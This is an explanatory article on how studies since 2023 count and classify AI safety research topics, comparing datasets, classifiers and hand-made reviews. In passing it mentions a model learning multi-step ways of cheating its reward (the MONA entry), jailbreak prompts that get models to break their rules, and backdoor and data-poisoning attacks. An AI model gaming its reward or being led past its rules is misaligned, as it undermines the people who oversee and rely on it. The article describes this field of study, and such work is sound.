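# How the topics of AI safety research have shifted since 2023: the bibliometric evidence

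## What does it mean to measure the topics of AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through behaviour their developers did not intend or through deliberate misuse. Researchers in the field work on different problems. Some examine models' internals to see how they compute, some attack models, some write tests for companies and governments, and a few prove theorems about rational agents. Since 2023 several groups have tried to measure how much of the published work addresses each problem.

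Measuring the topics of AI safety research requires a definition of the field, and there is no agreed one. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus on what makes a research topic AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends from Georgetown University, faced the same problem because the field has no authoritative journal and the leading research repositories have no single category for it. ETO chose a broad definition, under which safety research aims to make AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. A broad definition like this includes work on robustness, uncertainty, explainability and sometimes fairness for any machine-learning model. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) chose a narrow definition, limited to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment,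 misuse and loss of control. A paper on making a car's image classifier more robust counts as safety research under ETO's definition but not under theirs.

### The main topics

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the field into three broad areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them. Most counts use finer lists, and the two most detailed have 17 to 19 topics. Seven topics matter most for what follows.

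Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings, for instance by finding which internal signals change when a language model processes a false statement.

Adversarial robustness is research on keeping a model's behaviour correct when someone has chosen its inputs to make it fail. In a well-known case, a few small stickers on a stop sign led a vision system to read it as a speed-limit sign. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find harmful or unintended behaviour, for example by searching for prompts that get a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse. The two overlap, so a paper that finds such prompts and then makes the chatbot resist them could go under either heading.

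Alignment training covers methods for training a model to behave as intended. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they preferred. RLHF only works where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work too long or difficult for a person to check unaided, for example by having a second model point out errors.

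Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes it as "formal theories of agency and decision-making". It is the theoretical topic that most datasets list separately. The broader category of conceptual and theoretical work includes any research that argues or proves things about AI systems in general without experiments on particular models.

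### Two shares and how they behave

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes it as a method that uses metadata such as citations, references, author information and keywords, and offers no insight into the thematic content of the articles. To count topics, researchers must therefore also sort papers by subject, and much of the disagreement between studies arises from this sorting.

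The set of papers a study counts is its corpus, fixed by its venues, years, language and inclusion rules. Two ratios then describe it:

Safety share = safety papers ÷ all papers in the corpus

Topic share = papers on one safety topic ÷ all safety papers in the same corpus and year

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 tracker of three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), provides examples of both safety share and topic share. In 2025, the three conferences accepted 12,249 papers, of which 744 were safety papers, a safety share of 6.1%. From 2019 to 2026, 657 of the 2,328 safety papers were on interpretability, a topic share of 28%.

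If every safety paper has exactly one topic, the topic shares in a year sum to 100%, so one topic can gain share only if another loses it. A topic can also lose share while its output grows. For example, a hypothetical field might publish 50 papers in one year, 20 of them on interpretability, and 1,000 papers a few years later, 300 of them on interpretability. The number of interpretability papers would have grown 15-fold, while their share would have fallen from 40% to 30%. A falling share shows only that the topic grew more slowly than the field, so finding out whether researchers left a topic also requires the paper counts.

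Topic shares are also unstable in years with few safety papers. The conference tracker has only nine for 2019, so relabelling one of them would move two topic shares by eleven percentage points each. Silva and Oduro flag years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable for the same reason. Comparisons that start from 2019 or 2020 can show large swings that depend on a few papers.

The studies since 2023 measure the field in four ways:

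- Classified proceedings: researchers collect every paper accepted at chosen conferences and sort it with an LLM classifier, a language model that reads a title and abstract and assigns the paper to a category by written rules. The conference tracker and Silva and Oduro both work this way.
- Large scholarly databases: researchers run a classifier over a very large collection of articles from many venues, as ETO does for its Research Almanac.
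- Keyword proxies: a yearly count of papers matching a search phrase serves as a rough stand-in for activity on a topic.
- Hand-made reviews: people read the year's output and list it by research agenda, a line of work joined by method, aim or people. Arb Research, a research consultancy, compiles one that takes in blog posts as well as papers.

### The mix before 2023

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown, produced the most careful early map of the academic literature. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. By reward learning they meant methods that let a system learn its goal from people, whereas in ordinary training the system maximises a fixed goal.

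They started from CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters according to which papers cite each other. They drew up a list of keywords from three overviews of the field, then picked out the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then read random samples of titles and abstracts to estimate how much of each cluster was relevant, and dropped those below 40%. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

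| Area | Content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification of systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making machine-learning models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
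| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, learning from human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Robustness accounts for 6,154 papers (40%), interpretability for 5,004 (33%) and reward learning for 4,039 (27%). Multiplying each cluster's count by its relevance rate gives roughly 5,600 papers for robustness, 4,200 for interpretability and 2,500 to 2,900 for reward learning. The last figure is a range because the brief gives two different rates for two of the clusters. The order is the same at either rate, and work on adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a model) is the largest topic. All eight clusters together made up less than 1% of the 1.9 million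 papers in AI-heavy clusters.

The brief has gaps as a baseline for later change, and Toner and Acharya acknowledge most of them. They call it exploratory and say that their three categories do not cover the whole field. Red-teaming, evaluations and agent foundations have no category of their own. Reward learning is the closest category to today's alignment training, but the work they found was mostly about robots, and they thought it an awkward fit with safety. They also set aside a cluster on natural language processing that included studies of how neural networks represent language, because they judged only about 16% of it relevant and found relevance hard to determine. Interpretability research on language models has since grown out of similar questions. Another cluster, of 1,268 papers on AI risk, superintelligence and the future of AI, contained much of the philosophical writing on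 safety. They described it in an appendix because it did not meet their requirement that half its papers be about AI.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers on about a dozen topics from 1985 to 2019, adjusting the queries until about 90% of sampled results were on topic. Interpretability, together with explainable AI, contributed most to the field's growth. Adversarial robustness also rose strongly, and value alignment grew from a very low base. But the journals that published most of this technical work were applied ones, led by *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords. Much of the counted work was therefore probably about explaining fairly small models to their users, which a narrow definition of safety would leave out. The queries were also uneven,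 since a paper had to contain the word "ethics" to count as value alignment, while "adversarial examples" was enough on its own for robustness.

Maps of the field made within the safety community look different. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. It aims to cover all formal publications from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a safety focus, about 360 in total, and includes some 570 other items collected less systematically. It excludes papers that would probably have been written without any concern about transformative AI, which removes most work on adversarial examples. The largest CSET cluster alone has twelve times as many papers as the core of this database.

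The rule proved hard to apply evenly. In the discussion below the database's announcement, one researcher pointed out that it listed DeepMind's robustness papers but left out university papers on almost identical questions. Riedel replied that most of the DeepMind papers should probably be left out too. The database separates only technical work from "meta" work such as forecasting and governance, so it can't be used to calculate each topic's share of the research. Its counts do show, though, that the choice of venues can affect the apparent trend. Formal technical papers from the safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop that Riedel and Deibel could not explain. But when they included work from all organisations and web content such as blog posts, the count rose from 125 to 161.

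*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) grouped texts by topic. The texts came from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and the preprint server arXiv. An algorithm clustered them by similarity without preset categories, and the researchers chose the number of clusters, five, partly by judgement. Alignment foundations was the largest with 988 texts, followed by value alignment (670), tool alignment (593), agent alignment (567) and governance (383). These sizes sum to 3,201, more than the 2,845 source articles the paper lists, so the shares are approximate, but foundations had close to a third. Theory appeared mainly on the forum and applied work mainly on arXiv. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, the tool alignment cluster, which had under a fifth of the total, combined interpretability, scalable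 oversight, adversarial training and the alignment of large language models.

Before 2023, the leading topic was adversarial robustness in the academic literature, as traced through citations, and foundational theory on the forum where much of the community published, so there is no single baseline. All four maps predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave safety researchers a new kind of system to study and brought many more people into the field. At the conferences in the 2026 tracker, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.1% in 2025. This increase does not show whether the mix of topics within safety research also changed, or by how much.

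## How do the automated datasets find and sort safety papers?

Researchers build an automated dataset by choosing which papers to collect, then writing rules that a program uses to decide which of them are about safety. Of the datasets described here, only the conference tracker and Silva and Oduro's dataset also sort the safety papers by topic in detail. The others measure the size of the field or the growth of single topics.

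### A trained classifier over a large database

The ETO Research Almanac draws on the largest collection, a corpus of more than 280 million articles from all fields. ETO's *Documentation* lists five sources for the corpus: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The same article often appears in several of them, so a program merges records that match on enough details, such as title and abstract. A preprint and its later conference version should count once. The merged record takes the earliest year, so a paper posted to arXiv in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024 counts as a 2023 paper in the Almanac but as a 2024 paper in a dataset built from proceedings.

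Two classifiers then run in turn. The first, trained on the subject tags of arXiv papers, picks out AI articles. The second looks for safety articles among them. ETO built the safety classifier in four steps:

1. Staff wrote a definition of AI safety research and revised it several times while using it to label articles.
2. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not.
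3. They assembled 83 simple rules, each of which guesses whether an article is about safety. Most of the rules look for keywords or use the venue or year of publication.
4. They used the rules to give rough labels to a larger set, which included 15,000 articles that nobody had read, and trained a statistical model on those labels.

On hand-labelled articles held back for testing, 73.1% of those the model tagged as safety were about safety, so about one in four was a false positive. The model found 79.8% of all the safety articles. The share of false positives may well be higher in the full corpus, because staff picked many of the labelled articles as likely to concern safety, whereas safety is a small part of AI research. Even a low rate of false alarms among the other AI articles would add many wrong ones. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges the false positives and asks readers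 to treat the counts as estimates. If the rules that use publication year favour recent articles, the classifier itself produces part of the growth it measures.

The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, testing and the ways people interact with AI systems. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent clusters of safety research. However, ETO leaves out research agendas and most work on privacy, and says that papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research are less likely to qualify. The Almanac would therefore exclude some conceptual writing about advanced AI that a narrow definition would count as safety.

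According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, it covers only public research with an English title or abstract. The merged corpus also has few Chinese-language publications because ETO has lost access to much of that data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) moved the period covered forward to 2019–2024, but the latest two years in the corpus may be materially incomplete because new articles take time to reach the underlying databases. The main limitation for measuring topics is that the Almanac's AI safety page gives figures by country, organisation and company but not by safety topic, so nobody can calculate topic shares from it.

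### Language models reading conference proceedings

The conference tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Its LLM classifier, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigns each paper to one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier models and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

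The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability or scalable oversight, and scores how centrally it addresses safety on a 7-point rubric. The tracker's builders published the prompts, the results and the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check any label. They describe the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes as inherently fuzzy. They also note that much safety research appears outside these proceedings, in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts.

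Silva and Oduro collected papers published at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four are general AI and machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover natural language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). They included only main-track papers, leaving out workshops, the "Findings" volumes of the language conferences, and tracks for datasets and benchmarks. After they dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 remained, about three-quarters of them from the four general conferences.

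Silva and Oduro classify papers in two stages. First, a lightweight screen assigns every paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They tuned the screen for recall, to miss as few relevant papers as possible. When it is unclear whether a paper belongs in safety or ethics, the model keeps it, because the second stage can remove a paper kept by mistake but cannot recover one the screen has dropped.

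The second stage uses a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of borderline cases. The model scores how central safety or ethics is to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal in weight to others, and 3 for the primary goal. Dropping the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 of the 3,172 safety candidates, and the model assigned each of these to one of 19 safety subdomains. Running the long prompt only on candidates cost about 81% less than running it on every paper. This filter is the least certain of the labels tested, since a second language model agreed with it less often than with the others, after allowing for chance.

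The prompts include rules for subjects that more than one class could claim:

| Subject | Counts as safety | Goes to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | General insight into how models represent information or reason, even in toy models | Explanations for people affected by a system (ethics); after-the-fact explanations of narrow or deployed models (reliability) |
| Adversarial robustness | Large language models and agents | Narrow vision models (reliability) |
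| Privacy | Attacks that extract data from large language models | Privacy-preserving learning (ethics) |
| Social bias in language models | Studies that treat it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models | Other studies (ethics) |

These rules treat the two largest topics of the older academic literature unequally. An interpretability paper can qualify however small the model it studies, but a robustness paper qualifies only if it concerns language models or agents. In 2020 much of the research on robustness was about image classifiers, so few robustness papers could have been classed as safety papers that year. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models and agents, their papers began to qualify, which probably explains some of the later growth in the share of safety papers about attacks and defences.

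Agreement between the tracker and Silva and Oduro's dataset is also weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated studies. The two datasets have nearly identical class names, both were built using DeepSeek models, and the tracker's whole corpus comes from three of Silva and Oduro's ten venues. An error in how these models classify abstracts could appear in both datasets.

### Keywords first, then a language model

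*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how often safety and ethics researchers work together, which required a sample of both literatures. Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025. Their venues overlap heavily with Silva and Oduro's but also include the Findings volumes and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They also kept workshop papers, demos and tutorials that appear in the proceedings. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML are missing because the databases they used did not yet have them.

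The first filter used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, chosen by hand from surveys of the two fields. The safety list runs from specialist terms such as "reward hacking" and "corrigibility" to everyday ones such as "testing", "validation" and "honesty". A paper passed if its title or abstract contained at least one keyword from either list. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%. The ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56%.

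They therefore added a second filter, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to check in batches of eight whether each remaining paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. The prompt defines safety broadly, as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. It excludes papers that only apply AI to another field, papers on ordinary cybersecurity, and surveys or datasets that contribute nothing new on safety or ethics. About 11,800 papers passed the keyword filter, and 6,442 passed both filters.

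The two filters worked unevenly across the two conferences. The language model removed 2% of the keyword matches from ICLR and 47% of those from NeurIPS, although the conference tracker finds similar safety shares at both. The keyword filter had let through a much larger share of NeurIPS papers, and the final shares were close, at 5.7% and 6.7%. The totals may therefore be sound, but comparing individual venues would need more care.

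Roytburg and Miller use Gemini's classification only to decide whether a paper stays in the analysis. They then label the paper by dividing the number of its safety keywords by the total number of its keywords. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between means mixed. A paper that Gemini classifies as safety can therefore be labelled mixed because its abstract also contains "transparency", which is on the ethics list. Roytburg and Miller's broad definition of safety also has a large effect, since Silva and Oduro put only 27% of the matching safety papers in their own safety class.

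### Counting arXiv papers by keyword

Keyword proxies take the least work and usually have no second filter. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field with data up to June 2026, uses them for 23 research directions. Each query joins a phrase and its synonyms with OR, so the query for RLHF also finds papers on reward models and preference optimization. The queries search titles and abstracts within arXiv subject categories chosen for each direction, such as computer vision and security for adversarial robustness. The author then counts the matching papers by submission year.

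Safety papers are hard to find by keyword because safety researchers share much of their vocabulary with other researchers. "Interpretability" is common throughout machine learning and can describe any model whose outputs people can make sense of. In an early version of the genealogy, searching for the bare word brought in almost all of general machine learning. The author replaced it with narrower terms, including "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", and the count fell severalfold. However, the narrower query will miss interpretability papers that use none of those terms. Results for "truthfulness" were mostly ordinary language-processing research on factual errors, so the author marked that series as highly noisy and left it out of the total for the field.

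"Alignment" has several unrelated meanings. Silva and Oduro point out that it can refer to image registration, the process of lining up two pictures of the same scene. Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes how an annual review of safety research gathered its papers. The reviewers' arXiv search for the word also returned papers on sequence indexing, which they had to filter out.

Terms also become popular at different times from the research they describe. "Agent foundations" barely appears in the genealogy's arXiv counts before 2024, although researchers had been working on the subject for at least a decade. A rising count may therefore reflect more people doing the work, the same people adopting a new name for it, or both.

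The separate counts can't be added up to a total, because a paper can match several queries and be counted several times. Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, falls within the RLHF query, and activation steering falls within interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety* therefore also uses a single combined query of safety-specific phrases, which counts each paper once. This gives a better estimate of the field's growth but doesn't divide it into topics. Keyword proxies can show how fast one topic grew, but they don't give topic shares in the strict sense, because the topics overlap and their queries differ in breadth.

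Following citations, unlike searching for keywords, finds papers whatever words they use. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read and summarised the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as safety research. The resulting collection leans towards the subjects of the first 350 papers. The author also suspects that papers from 2020 and 2021 are missing, which would exaggerate growth since then.

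### Where an attack on an image classifier would go

Suppose a 2022 ICML paper presents a new way to alter photographs of road signs so that an image classifier misclassifies them. Its abstract contains the phrase "adversarial examples" but no mention of AI safety.

A paper on an adversarial attack against a narrow vision model belongs in ETO's Almanac because ETO's definition explicitly includes adversarial inputs. The classifier could still miss it, as it missed a fifth of the safety articles in testing. Silva and Oduro explicitly class work on narrow vision models as reliability, so the paper would not reach their second stage. If the target were a chatbot that accepts images, they would count the same attack as safety.

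The conference tracker has a similar reliability class, and the paper would probably go there too, though the evidence is mixed. Adversarial robustness was the tracker's largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, before chatbots were common, so its model probably counted some papers on older kinds of system as safety research. But it found only 48 safety papers in 2022, so it must have left out most of that year's research on adversarial examples.

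Whether Roytburg and Miller's dataset would include a paper on adversarial examples depends on the paper's wording. They published only about 80 of their 114 safety keywords. The published ones include "AI robustness", "adversarial testing" and "black-box models" but not "adversarial examples". If the abstract described an attack on "black-box models", the paper would pass the first filter, which matches keywords. The second filter, a language model, would probably keep it because the prompt counts robustness as safety. If the paper matched no keyword, the first filter would remove it before it reached the language model.

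A keyword proxy for adversarial robustness would probably count the paper if its authors posted it to arXiv. The genealogy's combined query would probably miss it, because the abstract contains no phrase specific to safety.

Whether a dataset includes a paper depends as much on the venue as on these rules. Researchers present many attacks on image classifiers at computer-vision conferences such as CVPR, which none of the three conference datasets covers. If the same paper appeared there, it would be missing from all three however they defined safety, but ETO could still find it.

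| Dataset | Corpus | Years | Definition of safety | Method | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO Research Almanac | AI articles with an English title or abstract, from a merged corpus of over 280 million records | 2019–2024 | Broad; includes explainability and bias | Classifier trained on 2,806 hand-labelled articles and 83 rules | No safety topics; false positives; little Chinese-language work; latest years incomplete |
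| Conference tracker | 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | Narrow | Language model; four classes, 17 subdomains, 7-point score | No workshops, preprints or blog posts; no NeurIPS 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 main-track papers from ten venues | 2020–2025 | Narrow | Screen tuned for recall, then removal of side notes; 19 subdomains | No workshops, preprints, or dataset and benchmark tracks; second-stage filter less certain |
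| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve venues | 2020–2025 | Broad | Keywords, then a language model | No detailed safety topics; no NeurIPS or ICML 2025; uneven filtering |
| arXiv keyword proxies in *A genealogy of AI safety* | arXiv papers matching a query | 2015 to mid-2026 | Set by the phrases in each query | Synonyms searched in titles and abstracts | Unrelated meanings; overlapping topics; changes in terminology |

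## How do the annual reviews of research agendas differ from paper counts?

The automated datasets start from a fixed collection of papers and pick out the ones about safety. Hand-made reviews usually start from known lines of research, then look for work in each. This lets the compilers include blog posts, company reports and projects that have published little or have stopped. It also leaves more to their judgement, and they have changed their methods every year.

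### How the shallow reviews are made

The main series of such reviews began in 2023. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition and covers the year to 30 November 2025. The compilers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They define AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects on the world.

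The annual reviews leave out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, general capability tests, and work close to products, such as technical standards. On misuse, they are stricter than Silva and Oduro's narrow definition of safety. In practice the boundary is loose, because the red-teaming entry includes many papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

The review covers about 70 research agendas, some much more organised than others. Some are coherent programmes, such as Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network. "Iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting a model's outputs through training, is at the other extreme. Teams at most AI companies do it, and it has no leader. A full entry describes the agenda and how it is supposed to reduce risk, names some researchers, funders and critiques, estimates the number of full-time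 staff, and lists the year's outputs.

The compilers found and sorted the outputs in five steps:

1. They collected about 3,300 candidate links. These came from arXiv searches for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", the papers of about 120 safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and every post about AI on LessWrong, a related discussion site. They also used other people's link collections, conference pages and Twitter.
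2. A language model filtered the links for relevance and suggested an agenda for each.
3. This step missed some kinds of work systematically, so the compilers went through a more cautiously filtered list by hand and reclassified the links.
4. Team members divided the agendas among themselves and wrote the entries, splitting or merging agendas and adding links as they went.
5. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft, and the compilers then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the parts they knew best.

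The compilers also tried having an AI system work out the list of agendas from the papers, but they found the results poor, so they kept a list drawn up by people.

The review can list the same work under several agendas. For example, MONA is a Google DeepMind training method meant to stop a model from learning multi-step ways of cheating its reward. The paper on it appears under "Mild optimisation", which covers systems that don't push a goal to extremes, and under an agenda on using existing models to improve later ones. Some repeats look accidental. Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models, appears twice in the red-teaming entry. The review's roughly 800 links therefore outnumber the separate works, and dividing an agenda's links by 800 does not give the share of works on that topic.

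The number of outputs listed for an agenda is also a poor guide to how many people work on it. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, yet the two entries with that name list only 18 outputs. Sparse coding, an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal signals into simpler features, has 44 outputs from an estimated 50 to 100 staff.

### Why shares cannot be compared between editions

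The reviews grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers explain the increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase in 2025 probably came from looking harder. The compilers also doubled the time they spent on each entry, which had been about an hour in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024; the first two names are forum usernames).

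| Edition | Links | How the compilers found work | Main headings | Where evaluations appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 200 | Agendas they had heard of, with at least one person recently active | Understand existing models; control the thing; make AI solve it; theory | Under "understand existing models" |
| 2024 | About 300 | The 2023 list, all Alignment Forum posts, and searches of arXiv and conferences | The same four, plus safety by design and miscellaneous | Under "understand existing models" |
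| 2025 | About 800 | About 3,300 candidate links, plus manual additions | Labs; black-box safety; white-box safety; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent first; evals | Under their own heading |

A wider search can change the mix of topics as well as the total. In 2023 the compilers did not look for work by academics who don't describe their work as alignment. In 2024 they tried to find research that never appears on the forums, and in 2025 they searched arXiv systematically. Topics that academics favour would probably have gained links even if nobody had changed subject.

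The reviews' main division also changed in 2025, from understanding models versus controlling them to black-box versus white-box safety. Black-box methods work on a model's behaviour, while white-box methods use its internals. Evaluations became a main heading because there were so many of them.

Activation engineering, which steers a model's output by changing its internal signals while it runs, shows how much changes in the reviews' categories matter. The compilers listed it under both interpretability and control in 2023, under control alone in 2024, and in 2025 under white-box safety, which they treat as another name for interpretability. Someone comparing the three editions would see interpretability lose this work and then regain it, even if the research itself had not changed.

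Individual agendas are also hard to track across editions. Several entries in the earlier editions were named after organisations, such as Leap or EleutherAI, whereas the 2025 compilers grouped work more by type of solution. They describe their list as specific to that year and expect to revise it again. A fair comparison would require sorting the links from all three editions under one set of headings, and even that would not correct for the wider search.

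No 2026 edition of the review had appeared by 5 December 2026. It may not be due yet, since the 2024 edition came out on 29 December 2024. The compilers may also change the format, since one of them told a reader they were considering updating the review continuously instead of once a year.

### Errors that readers found

After the 2025 edition came out, a reader from AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, reported errors in the company's entry. The three listed outputs had links to real work, but their titles did not match any existing paper or post. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, with a placeholder for a web address. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique, and could not tell how many other entries had the same problem. The compilers have since corrected the entry, which now lists three real papers and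 no critique.

They said that they had written the review entirely themselves and used language models only for simple, supervised tasks. These included extracting details such as titles from web pages, which could plausibly have caused the error. The entry listed three outputs both before and after the correction, so the mistake did not affect the count. But invented text did get past the manual checks, and Arb Research has not published an error rate like the one ETO gives for its classifier.

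Omissions affect the counts more directly. When the 2024 edition came out, a researcher pointed out that it left out his agenda, "Social-instinct AGI", which had been in the 2023 list and which he was still working on. The compilers put it back. A reader who had compared the two lists before then would have concluded that the agenda had ended. The 2025 compilers warn that the absence of a paper or researcher from their list is not strong evidence of irrelevance.

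### A table of events

The genealogy of AI safety that provides the arXiv keyword counts also includes a hand-made table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, covering 129 organisations and people and 18 research directions. An event may be the founding of an organisation, a publication, a grant or a new law. Each entry lists the year, the type of event, the research direction, who was involved, a source, any sum of money and the author's confidence in the entry.

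The author warns that the number of events in a direction reflects how much was recorded rather than how much happened, and recommends publications and money as better guides to activity. The records for recent years are much fuller. The author went through primary sources several times for those years but relied on retrospective accounts for 2005 to 2015. This is partly why 2024 has more events than any other year.

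Shares of events are also hard to interpret because the early counts are tiny and the kinds of event change over time. Foundations and strategy make up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013, but the table has only nine events for that period. Every event up to 2012 is the founding of an organisation, while foundings make up only about 28% of events from 2024 to 2026. Comparing the two periods therefore means comparing a few new institutes with a mixture of papers, grants, laws and companies.

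A direction can also disappear from the table while research on it continues. The last event recorded for reward modelling (training a model to predict what people prefer) is from 2017. Researchers kept publishing about it under the name RLHF, and the author's arXiv counts for that topic rise every year from 2021 to 2025.

The table is also not an independent check on the shallow reviews, because its research milestones for 2024 and 2025 come from them.

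### Systematic reviews

Like an automated dataset, a systematic review follows a written search procedure, but people read and classify the papers. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. To match, a paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system.

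The search found 2,666 papers. The researchers added another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, hoping to catch important preprints. They then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and kept 383, about one in seven. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow field.

The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use the range of subjects to argue that safety research extends well beyond existential risk. Their search somewhat favours that conclusion, because "robust" is a common word throughout machine learning and they left out forum posts and most preprints. They also searched less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the review mostly describes the field before researchers turned to language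 models.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares AI safety with AI ethics using a larger corpus of 3,550 papers. The ethics half has 1,770 papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to safety, so for the safety half Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers to their earlier 383, making 1,780. They took the new papers, up to 9 July 2025, from individual researchers and from the websites of 35 organisations, including AI companies, robotics groups, philosophy institutes and the UK AI Security Institute. A topic's size in this corpus therefore depends partly on which organisations they chose, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

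One of the two researchers classified all the papers from their titles and abstracts, choosing up to three categories for each from lists of 56 risks and 70 ways of reducing them. The papers and categories appeared in random order to limit the effects of habit. Because only one person classified the papers, we don't know how often a second would have agreed. The shares can add up to more than 100% because a paper can have more than one category.

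The most common risk in this second corpus was system misspecification, which covers poor design choices and unreliable benchmarks. In the first corpus, it was noise and outliers. This difference does not show that the field's interests moved between 2023 and 2025, because 78% of the papers in the safety half are new, most of the new papers come from a different kind of source, and the categories also changed. The published charts combine all years, but the researchers have released the labelled data, so others could work out yearly figures.

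### What hand-made reviews catch and miss

The shallow reviews include research that never reaches a conference. Arb Research notes that OpenAI now publishes much of its safety work in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. The 2025 edition also lists a post in which interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported negative results with sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and said they were giving the method lower priority. That decision would show up in a count of conference papers only later, if the number of papers fell. It would not show up in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's corpora at all, because they exclude blog posts.

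The shallow reviews also list agendas with no recent public output. The 2025 edition has one section for those without public output that year and another, the "Graveyard", for those known to be inactive. In most cases the compilers asked the people involved whether the review had missed anything. It can still be hard to tell whether an agenda has ended. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, in May 2024. The 2024 edition presented the work as continuing under another name, and a reader objected that the team had dissolved and its leaders had left. One of the compilers replied that related work was going on elsewhere in the company.

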